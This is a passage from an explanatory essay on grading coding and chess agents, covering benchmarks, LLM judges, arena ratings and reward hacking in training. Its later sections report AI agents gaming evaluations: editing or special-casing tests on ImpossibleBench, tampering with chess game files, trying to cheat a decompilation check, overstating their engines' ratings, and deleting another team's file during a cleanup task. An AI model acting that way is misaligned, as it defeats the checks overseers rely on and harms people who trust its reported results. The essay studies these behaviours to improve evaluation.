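Both versions print identical text, so a test of the program's output cannot distinguish them. But the maintainer made the first form a blocker, so the second scores zero.

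The difference only matters if somebody changes LOG_WARNING later. Suppose a programmer changes it to send warnings to a file. In the first version, the whole message goes to the file. In the second, only the first line does, and the other lines still appear on the screen. The programmer may not notice, because nothing about the function suggests that parts of its messages bypass it.

It is less clear that this justifies a zero. The task description asks for LOG_WARNING wherever the program prints "warning:" and a message, and Opus 4.8 arguably did that. When a hidden test in SWE-bench required something the description left out, OpenAI's auditors counted this as a fault in the test if the agent could not reasonably have inferred the requirement. FrontierCode deliberately leaves out requirements that it expects the agent to infer, as a human contributor would. It is a matter of the maintainer's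 judgement whether a good contributor would have inferred this one. Making it a blocker was a second decision. As a non-blocker, it would have lowered the patch's score only slightly.

It takes experience to think of this requirement, but once the maintainer has explained it, an ordinary test could check for it. The test would replace LOG_WARNING with a version that writes to a file, trigger a long warning, and confirm that every line reaches the file.

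### FrontierCode's scores and its maker

At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. If Opus 4.8 used the same settings throughout, it must have scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. The same model can therefore look very strong or very weak, depending on which tasks the reported score covers.

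Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of FrontierCode in October. Its tasks need larger changes and have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent has to fix both. The table shows the scores on the old and new versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
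|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

More blockers alone would lower every score, because a patch that misses even one scores zero. If a patch meets each blocker independently with the same probability, 43% more blockers would turn a pass rate of P into P^1.43. Opus 5.5 would then drop from 54.6% to about 42%, slightly below its actual result. Kimi K3 would drop from 44.2% to about 31%, but it actually fell to 17.7%. The other changes, such as the larger tasks, probably hurt the weaker models more. This calculation is rough, because the two versions use different tasks and a score also includes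 the non-blockers.

Cognition has an obvious conflict of interest because it writes the criteria, runs the tests and sells one of the models tested, SWE-2. In September, its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1, and was 64% cheaper. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark from another organisation, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

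But the evidence of favouritism is weak. On the new version, SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among these eight models, and Cognition published the result. The drop could also have happened without overfitting to the old version. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, whose score fell just as much. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, so the gains from the extra training carried over to the new tasks.

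The newest scores come from Anthropic's comparison at the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports version 2.0 scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 ran at a very high level of reasoning effort and the Gemini model at a medium one. More effort does not always help, since Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum setting, where it cost $44.70 per task, than at the setting below.

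Outsiders can check part of this. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* includes a separate implementation of version 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. With that many tasks, a score near 45% has a standard error of up to about four points, so a lead of six points is suggestive but not conclusive. An attempt gets zero if the agent looked up the solution, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a similar penalty in the previous version. But the tasks and criteria are still Cognition's, and the company keeps them private so that models cannot learn them in training. As a result, other maintainers cannot object to a blocker like the one for LOG_WARNING.

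Cognition's quality control gives some support to METR's finding that maintainers often reject code their project had merged. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because reviewers had found problems in unusual cases. In one task, an agent found a security hole in the accepted code, and Cognition reported it to the project.

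### Language models as judges

A person or a program has to read the code to judge whether it meets a criterion such as readability. FrontierCode uses a language model, which is cheap and fast but may give a different verdict on the same code the next time. Zhou and Shbita examined ComplexBench, a benchmark of complicated instructions in which a model judge answers prepared questions about each output. When the same judge scored the same outputs several times, the totals varied by up to 2%. Switching between the English and Chinese versions of the tasks changed scores by 2% to 4%.

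A variation of that size could reverse the order of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, which are 1.7 points apart on FrontierCode. Errors on individual blockers would distort scores more. If a model judges three blockers and wrongly fails each one 2% of the time, about 6% of good patches score zero.

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a consistent preference, such as one for code with many comments. Zhou and Shbita therefore used two judges from different developers, which helps unless both have the same bias.

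A grader can also be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. IFEval, another instruction-following benchmark, uses fixed rules to check features such as length and required keywords. Zhou and Shbita tested a program that produced "AAA" whatever the instructions were. It scored 17.55, almost as high as GPT-2, an early language model, which scored 19.72.

They advise using rules for whatever rules can decide and asking the judge narrow questions about the rest. They tried this on diagrams in Mermaid, a text format that software turns into drawings. A parser can check whether a diagram is valid Mermaid, which leaves the judge with questions such as whether the steps follow logically. FrontierCode divides the work in much the same way.

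Zhou and Shbita also recommend reporting the criteria separately. In one experiment, they changed the prompt for a small Llama model, and its score for logic rose from 67.71 to 80.58 while its overall score fell. Anyone looking only at the total would have rejected a change that fixed the problem they were working on. FrontierCode's total loses even more information, because a patch that does not compile gets the same zero as the two-part warning from Opus 4.8.

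### Ratings from votes

A rubric requires somebody to say in advance what a good result looks like. When nobody can, people may still be able to say which of two results they prefer. Chatbot Arena, the best-known site that collects such preferences, lets a visitor type any request and shows answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer or a tie before the site names the models.

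To turn the votes into a ranking, arenas use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A model with strength 3 should therefore win 60% of the votes against a model with strength 2. Arenas usually convert strengths into ratings with Rᵢ = 400 log₁₀ sᵢ, plus a constant that sets the level of the scale. This gives the Elo formula from chess, with votes in place of games. In this example, the first model is rated 70 points above the second.

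A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. With these ratings, the formula predicts the same number of wins for each model as it actually had, counting a tie as half a win. Chess federations update ratings after each game or tournament because players get better or worse. A released language model normally stays the same, so an arena can fit ratings to all its votes at once, regardless of their order.

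The noise is also similar to that in chess. Against an equally good opponent, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points. This is about 10 points with 1,200 votes and one point with 120,000.

But voters have no rule for deciding which answer wins, and two voters can prefer different answers from the same pair. If model A wins 60% of votes against model B, everyone might prefer A on 60% of requests, or 60% of voters might always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. The two models get the same ratings in both cases, although in the second case someone in the minority should clearly choose B.

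Preferences also don't have to fit on a single scale. Suppose A gets 60 of 100 votes against B, B gets 60 of 100 against C, and A and C get 50 each against each other. The best-fitting ratings put A about 23 points above B, and B the same distance above C. They predict 53% for A against B, 53% for B against C, and 57% for A against C, so every prediction is wrong. This can happen in chess when one player's style troubles another. It is probably more common with votes, because different people vote on different kinds of requests.

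### Style and selective entry

Voters reward some things that have little to do with whether an answer is right. To estimate the effect of style, a statistician can add a term to the model:

log odds that i beats j = bᵢ − bⱼ + g × (difference in style)

Here b is the natural logarithm of a model's strength, and the difference in style might be how much longer i's answer is. If longer answers win more often than expected from the models' strengths, g is positive. The values of b then rank the models with the effect of length removed.

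In 2024, the operators of Chatbot Arena adjusted its ranking for the length of answers and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment may go too far, since some answers are longer because they include something useful. The votes alone can't show how much of the effect of length comes from padding.

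*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere and several universities, criticised the arena for letting some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the highest-rated of 27 versions would inflate its rating even if all were equally good. The highest of 27 independent estimates is on average about two standard errors above the true value, so with a standard error of 10 points, the chosen version would be overrated by about 20 points. Rating it again with only new votes would remove that error, much as Fishtest's second stage catches changes that passed the first by chance.

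Selection also favours whatever voters like. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place in the arena. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that the arena collected votes and requests unevenly. Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of the data, while 83 open models together received about 30%. More data makes a model's rating more precise and gives its developer more examples of what voters ask for.

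The operators disputed parts of the criticism, arguing that any developer was free to submit more versions and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. But they were open to changing how they chose which models to show, and they later made the style-adjusted ranking the default. That adjustment corrects for long answers and heavy formatting, but not for picking the best of 27 results.

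Head-to-head comparisons have since spread to larger pieces of work. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) includes AA-3D, in which human graders rate interactive 3D scenes that models built. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 1,318 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,271. If these points work like Elo ratings, graders would prefer Astra's scene over Fable's about 57% of the time.

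Another of the company's benchmarks, AA-Briefcase, scores office work both by head-to-head comparison and against written requirements. Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.2 in the comparisons, by 1,800 points to 1,785, but Fable 5.2 meets the requirements more often. On the Elo scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, so the difference in ranking could be noise. It could also be real, because people may prefer a document that meets fewer of the requirements. A client whose requirements are all in writing has a reason to choose Fable 5.2, but one who will only know what they want when they see it may do better with Opus 5.5.

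## Checkable software tasks and open-ended chess tasks

Some software tasks are about as easy to grade as a game of chess. If the shop owner wanted an exact copy of an old booking program, for example, anyone could check the new program by comparing it with the old one. But some chess tasks need a panel of experts to grade them.

### Rebuilding a game from its finished program

Companies sell video games as machine instructions, which a program called a compiler produces from source code. The compiler throws away the comments and most of the names, so the instructions are very hard for people to read. Decompilation means reconstructing source code from these instructions. In its strictest form, matching decompilation, the new source must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that agents can run this check for hours without anyone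 grading their work. It also credits volunteers, who had already spent five or six years on many of the games that AI recently helped to finish.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that started without such a check. Its agents were rebuilding a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). Three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and left out parts they thought unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory reads with lookups that took orders of magnitude longer.

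The reviewing agent could compare the code with the original game. But the team had also asked for modernised code that would run on other systems, so a difference could be a mistake or an improvement. The reviewer tended to accept whatever justification the other agents had written in their comments. Heumann thought the problem was that the team had never properly defined "correctness". The team postponed the modernisation and added an automatic comparison with the original, so that they had a goal a machine could check.

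According to Tom's Hardware, the agents first tried to cheat the new check. By October 2026, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The 16% that were present but didn't match aren't necessarily wrong, since different sequences of instructions can do the same thing.

Convoluted source code also passes the check if it compiles to the same bytes as the original. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, quotes Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games and thinks a good match should look like something a developer of that era would plausibly have written. The check even rejects some improvements. Heumann's team had originally wanted security fixes, but a function with a repaired security hole no longer matches the original.

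The website decomp.dev used to display how much of each game its volunteers had matched. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the site announced its closure on 15 October. Its administrator, known as Encounter, wrote that the percentages had become "a hollow numbers game" for people who wanted to burn tokens. The percentages were still accurate, but because of AI, a rising percentage no longer meant that people were working together on a game, as it had when every fraction of a percent took human effort.

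### A compiler and a stopwatch

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that the project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost about $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code. The most demanding test was whether the compiler could build a copy of Linux that boots.

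When Linux fails to boot, it is hard to tell which of its thousands of files the compiler got wrong. Carlini therefore had the agents compile a random selection of the files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established one. If Linux then worked, the fault had to be in a file outside that selection. GCC served the same purpose here as the original game did in decompilation.

Booting Linux doesn't test everything people want from a compiler. Linux consists of valid code, so booting it can't show whether the compiler reports errors in invalid code. Carlini also wrote that the new compiler, even with every optimisation switched on, produced slower code than GCC did with none. The compiler still relied on GCC for a small part of the startup code, and he judged its source code reasonable but well below an expert's standard.

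Other benchmarks measure speed directly. *KernelBench* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) asks models to write faster versions of programs that run on graphics processors. Its score is

fast_p = share of tasks where the program is correct and more than p times as fast as the reference

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 programs right, of which 25 are faster than the reference and 10 are more than twice as fast. Its fast₁ score is then 25% and its fast₂ score is 10%. Someone has to choose the machine and the input sizes, as Fishtest's developers have to choose a time control. The benchmark checks correctness by comparing outputs on random inputs, so a program that fails only in rare cases can pass. The score also doesn't measure how hard the faster program is to understand or change.

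### Chess engines written by agents

A chess engine is software that can be graded unusually well. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) uses this to compare programs in very different languages. Between February and April 2026, Acher had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build 34 engines in 17 languages, including Java, Rust, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and Brainfuck (a deliberately awkward language with only eight commands). Acher gave no advice about chess or programming methods beyond requests such as "improve the Elo".

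A programmer can test exactly whether an engine implements the rules of chess correctly by having it count all the sequences of legal moves up to some length and comparing the counts with published values. From the starting position, there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three. A mistake in a rule such as castling usually changes the count at some depth. Most of the agents set up this test without being asked, and most also arranged matches against Stockfish to estimate their engine's rating.

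Acher and Jézéquel then measured the ratings again, with the same opponents and time limits for every engine that could take part. Each row of the table shows one engine, with a 95% confidence interval for the new measurement.

| Language | Agent's estimate | Measured rating |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 |
| Rust, later attempt | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 |
| Rust, earlier attempt | 2110 | 1841 ± 99 |
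| C++ | 2087 | 1709 ± 111 |
| Assembly | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 |
| Ruby | 920 | 1346 ± 72 |
| SQL | 900–1020 | 523 ± 297 |

An early post by Acher, which Lifeboat reproduced, said that some of the engines exceeded 2000 Elo. The agents had claimed this for six engines, but the new measurement put only the Java engine above 2000, and the confidence interval for its rating extends down to 1964. Of the 23 engines with both an estimate and a measurement, the agents had overrated 19 by at least 87 points and underrated three.

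Playing more games would not have fixed these estimates. When Acher and Jézéquel repeated the agents' own procedures for 11 engines, nine results came within 150 points of the original claims, but the average was still 348 points above the external measurement. The agents had used very short time limits and relied on Stockfish's adjustable strength setting, which was inaccurate at the top of its range. On Acher's computer, Stockfish set to 2400 played at about 2050, so an agent whose engine scored evenly against it would overrate the engine by about 350 points.

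The agents used these estimates to decide which changes to keep and when to stop, so they needed fair tournaments even though winning at chess is a clear goal. When Acher restarted work on a C engine with better-calibrated opponents, its measured rating rose from 1415 to 1798 at a cost of about $30. That was a single run, but it suggests that the agent could have made a much stronger engine with better tests.

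The request was also less clear than it seemed. Codex's early drafts of a chess engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, used CSS only to draw the board, while an existing Python library handled the chess. One of the Rust engines used a Rust library for the rules. This is normal practice among Rust programmers, so whether it counts as cheating depends on what the client meant by "write a chess engine". Game results couldn't settle whether an engine met the request, so the researchers had to inspect the code.

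Playing strength is also a very poor measure of code quality. One of the Brainfuck engines is a 5.6-megabyte file made up mostly of long runs of symbols. The language has no direct way to look up a square on the board, so each lookup takes about 20 kilobytes of code. The agent wrote a Python program to generate the file, and anyone who wanted to change the engine would have to change that program instead. A maintainer could write a rubric for code quality, but an engine earns the same points however unpleasant it is to maintain.

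These ratings are not the limit of what agents can do, because Acher ended most sessions when progress stalled. In June 2026, *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) announced an engine rated around 3200 that Claude had written in about a week under Hogarth's direction. Hogarth ran the training himself, as well as the testing, which the agents in Acher's experiment had done badly.

### Programs that compete

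*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) had language models write programs that play against each other in six games, including poker and a tank battle. A tournament lasts 15 rounds. In each round, a model has up to 30 turns to edit its code, the two programs compete, and both models receive the logs. Nothing carries over from earlier rounds except what a model has saved in its files. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments.

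Yang and colleagues call these objectives open-ended because nobody tells the model what to improve. But the result is as definite as in chess, since the rules of each game determine who wins.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, winning 69.9% of its tournaments, although it came fourth in poker. It didn't win any rounds against a program written by a human expert. After losing a round, it won the next less than a third of the time, compared with 71% of rounds overall. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that models adapt badly when a strategy fails. Some of the drop would happen even if models adapted well, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent.

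The code got messier as the tournaments went on. In human projects, the number of files usually levels off once the structure is in place, but here it kept growing at a nearly constant rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament, 18 of which it never used after the round in which it made them. Many had names like "analyze_round_13_v2.py". OpenAI's o3 created fewer than five files per tournament and came third overall.

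Tidiness therefore had no obvious effect on winning, at least over 15 rounds. Careful work didn't reliably help either. In almost 80% of rounds, nothing o3 had seen in the logs or its own tests justified its edits, and it checked its changes in only about one round in five. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may be tidier. But tidiness still wouldn't improve their results until the mess started making them lose rounds.

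### Proving a program correct

All of these graders test a program on a limited number of cases, whereas formal verification covers every possible input. Somebody writes the specification as a mathematical statement, and a person or a model writes a proof that the program satisfies it. A program called a proof checker then checks each step. If the checker accepts the proof, it is almost certainly correct, but the specification may still not describe what the client wanted.

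Suppose the specification for the shop's calendar requires only that no two confirmed appointments overlap. A program that refuses every booking meets it. The programmer could add that the calendar must accept any request for a free slot, but then "free" needs a definition, and the owner may not have mentioned that the shop closes on Sundays. A proof checker can't find this gap, because a program that accepts Sunday bookings would still meet the specification.

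A proof can cover only a narrow part of what a program should do. One chess engine in Acher and Jézéquel's study is written in Rocq, whose built-in proof checker rejects any function it can't confirm will finish. The agent gave part of the engine's search a counter that decreases with each deeper step, so the checker could confirm that the search always ends. A search that ended immediately and chose a random move would also have passed. The engine's rating, around 1300 to 1500 depending on the method, had to be measured by playing games.

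*Verina* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on each part of this work with 189 programming tasks in Lean, another language with a proof checker. In the first published results, with one attempt at each, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, a good specification for 51.0% and a valid proof for only 3.6%. A specification counted as good if it produced no false passes or false fails.

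Models have since become much better at writing proofs, but that doesn't solve the problem of judging a specification. Ye and colleagues could judge specifications because they had reference specifications that people had written and checked. A client who asks for new software usually has no such reference.

### Chess without a result to check

Many people who play chess against a computer don't want the strongest opponent. A beginner may prefer one that plays like other beginners, but a weakened engine often mixes excellent moves with strange blunders. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine networks trained to predict the moves people would play. The networks cover ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each learned from 12 million games between players of about the same level.

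The researchers tested Maia on games it had not seen and counted how often its first choice matched the human player's move. The best result was a little over 50%, compared with at most about 40% for Stockfish. Each network was also most accurate for players close to the level it had trained on.

Nothing can score 100% on this test, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. The test also rewards always choosing the most common move, which is slightly different from playing like a person. Suppose 70% of players at some level move a knight that is under attack, while 30% overlook the threat. A program that always moves the knight matches 70% of them but never makes the mistake. A program that makes the mistake 30% of the time behaves more like the group, yet it matches a random player's choice only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. This helps explain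 why the Maia bot trained on players rated around 1100 has reached a rating well above that on Lichess.

The quality of a chess puzzle is partly checkable. An engine can confirm that there is only one winning move, but people also want puzzles to be surprising and beautiful. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a model to produce puzzles and used engine searches to reward it for unique and counter-intuitive solutions. They treated a solution as counter-intuitive if the move looks bad at first and only a deeper search shows that it wins. With this training, the share of generated positions that met their standard for counter-intuitive puzzles rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% in an existing collection of Lichess puzzles.

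Those percentages come from an engine, which doesn't measure whether people would like a puzzle, so the researchers also asked chess experts to rate the puzzles. The experts found the generated puzzles more creative, enjoyable and counter-intuitive than puzzles from a book, and nearly as good as classic compositions. Three well-known experts, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, also reviewed a booklet of selected puzzles and praised their creativity. This is good evidence that the system can produce puzzles that experts admire, but weaker evidence about its typical puzzle, because the researchers chose which ones went in the booklet. Another panel might also prefer different puzzles, and nobody could use the rules of chess to prove either panel wrong.

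Explanations of moves are even harder to grade. An engine can check a claim that a move threatens checkmate, but not whether the reader understands why. An engine may choose a move after searching millions of positions, and a list of those positions would be accurate but useless to a beginner. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim et al., 2024) combined a chess engine with a language model to write commentary on moves. Human judges, and a second language model with help from an engine, rated the commentary for qualities such as accuracy and fluency.

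One way to evaluate an explanation is to test the reader. Schut and colleagues did something similar when they showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated ideas from AlphaZero's play. All four then did better on related positions, though four people are a small sample. Whether an explanation is good also depends on who it is for, just as whether a booking site is good depends on the shop. The same positions would probably have taught a beginner nothing.

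Chess and software therefore both include tasks with clear goals and tasks with unclear ones. The clearest software tasks had a standard for comparison before the agents started, such as the original game, GCC or the published move counts. A chess teacher has the complete rules and an engine stronger than any human, but still has to ask the pupil whether an explanation made sense.

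## What training does with an incomplete goal

A test suite that passes a few bad programs can still measure a coding agent fairly well. Using the same tests to train the agent is riskier, because training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever passed. If the tests leave out part of the goal, some of those passes will be reward hacking, which means scoring well without achieving the objective.

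### Learning from passes and failures

Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards usually starts with a model that can already write some code. One round of training has five steps:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at a task. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. An automatic grader, such as a test suite, gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
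3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that task.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the above-average attempts become more probable and the below-average ones less probable.
5. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, describe a small training run of 100 rounds, each with 16 attempts at 32 tasks, or 51,200 attempts in total. They used a common method called GRPO. In its usual form, the method weights each attempt by

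A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where r is the attempt's own reward. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that task.

The formula doesn't account for how an attempt passed, so a program that handles refunds correctly and one that merely returns the answers written in the tests both get +1.73.

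### When a third of the passes are false

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at the shop's refund feature. Ten solve the task, five pass the tests without solving it, and 85 fail the tests. A third of the 15 passing attempts are therefore false passes.

Something similar happened in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 security puzzles and examined every attempt. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the evaluation's files.

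An audit can correct an error of this size in a measurement, but training changes the mix of attempts. In a simple model, each round of training multiplies the ratio of real solutions to failures by one factor and the ratio of shortcuts to failures by another. The table shows the result after ten rounds, with invented factors of 2 for real solutions and 1.5 for shortcuts.

| | Before training | Both routes equally easy | Shortcut easier | Real solution easier |
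|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor for real solutions | | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Factor for shortcuts | | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Attempts that solve the task | 10% | 66.3% | 10.0% | 96.5% |
| Attempts that only satisfy the tests | 5% | 33.1% | 88.6% | 2.7% |
| Pass rate | 15% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| False share of passes | 33.3% | 33.3% | 89.9% | 2.7% |

The pass rate ends near 99% in all three cases, so a developer who looks only at the tests can't tell them apart. When the shortcut is easier, the share of attempts that really solve the task rises to about 24% after five rounds, then falls back to 10%. Stopping after five rounds would have produced an agent that solved the task more often, even though its pass rate would have been lower.

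A shortcut may be easier than a real solution because the same shortcut works on many tasks. A model that has learned to copy expected answers out of visible tests can do that for a booking site or a chess program, but a real solution takes new work each time.

In this case, training also raises the tests' false-pass rate, although nobody has edited the tests. Before training, they accept 5 of the 90 wrong attempts, or 5.6%. After ten rounds, they accept 98%, because nearly all the wrong attempts now exploit the tests' weakness. An audit done before training would therefore greatly understate the current rate.

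Selection can cause trouble even without training. If the owner's developer runs the original model up to ten times and keeps the first program that passes, the chance of a pass rises from 15% to 80%. A third of those passes are still false, so the chance of delivering a false pass rises from 5% to 27%. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that customers also select agents by giving the next job to whichever agent completed the last one. If they judge completion by a quick look at the site, they will favour agents whose work looks finished.

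### Goodhart's law and its exceptions

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The warning is useful, but it doesn't specify how quickly the measure fails, or whether it has to fail at all.

An equation that the geneticist George Price devised for evolution is more specific:

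change in the share with a trait = Cov(w, s) / w̄

Here s is 1 for an attempt that has the trait and 0 for one that does not, w is the number of copies of the attempt that go into the next round, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance. In the refund example, suppose the trait is using the shortcut and the next model imitates every passing attempt and no others. Then w̄ is 0.15 and the covariance is 0.05 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0425. The change is 0.0425 / 0.15 = 0.283, so the shortcut goes from 5% of attempts to 33% in one round.

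*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared this equation with simulated training and found that it matched the results very closely. Traits became more common when they correlated with high reward and rarer when they correlated with low reward. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts could not change, even if the grader would have rewarded it.

Training widens the gap between score and goal when some attempts use a shortcut and those attempts score higher than average. If attempts using the shortcut pass only 10% of the time and the average attempt passes 15% of the time, training will eliminate the shortcut. There is also no gap when the grader checks the objective itself, as it did when AlphaZero learned from the results of finished games.

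Training on checkable rewards doesn't always make a model more likely to follow its grader's preferences, either. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this effect by teaching models, at different stages of training, what the grader and another authority each preferred, then checking whose preferences the models followed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on an open model, Olmo 3, and did not find it. This suggests that the effect depends on the model or its training, though a single failed replication on one model can't show that the original result was wrong.

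### A chess agent with access to the files

A chess engine such as Stockfish can only output a move, so a good result has to come from good moves. An agent that can run commands on the computer has other ways to get a good result. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told language models to beat a strong chess engine. Some interfered with the game's files instead of winning by playing.

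The task given to the agent was incomplete, even though the rules of chess were complete. Those rules don't cover the computer that stores the position. A human player would assume that "win" means win by playing. The researchers could have made the task match the game by stating this, or by storing the board where the agent could not change it.

The agent could interfere with files only because it had broad access. But coding agents need that access for their normal work, which includes editing programs, running tests, and sometimes changing the tests.

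### Tests that contradict the request

Measuring how often an agent exploits its tests is usually hard, because somebody has to read each passing program. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking its instructions. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the written request.

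In the "one-off" version, the model changes one expected answer. For example, the correct count of certain numbers between 10 and 20 is two, but the altered test requires three. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second one requires a different answer, so no ordinary program can satisfy both. The agent's instructions are to follow the written request and not to modify the tests, so every pass is a violation and the ideal score is zero.

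For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that both the original human fix and an empty patch failed the altered tests. They discarded the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting ones that did not meet this condition. They could not run this check on the puzzles, which have no standard solutions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some wrote programs that recognised the test and returned the output needed to pass. Others changed the meaning of "equal" so that every comparison succeeded, or counted how many times the test had called a function and gave a different answer the second time.

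These rates measure how often GPT-5 cheats when it cannot pass the tests honestly. They don't mean that it cheated on half of its ordinary work, where the tests and the request usually agree. But an agent can also cheat on any task that is too hard for it, and the person who set the task may not know that it is too hard.

Newer models did somewhat better on similar tests. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

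### How often current agents cheat

The latest comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched a public tracker in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the company's test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

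Gray Swan's definition covers more than exploiting tests. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This freed up space, so the agent had literally done what it was told.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports higher rates for the same models. On its unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The two benchmarks use different scenarios, so neither gives a general rate of cheating that would apply to a shop's booking site.

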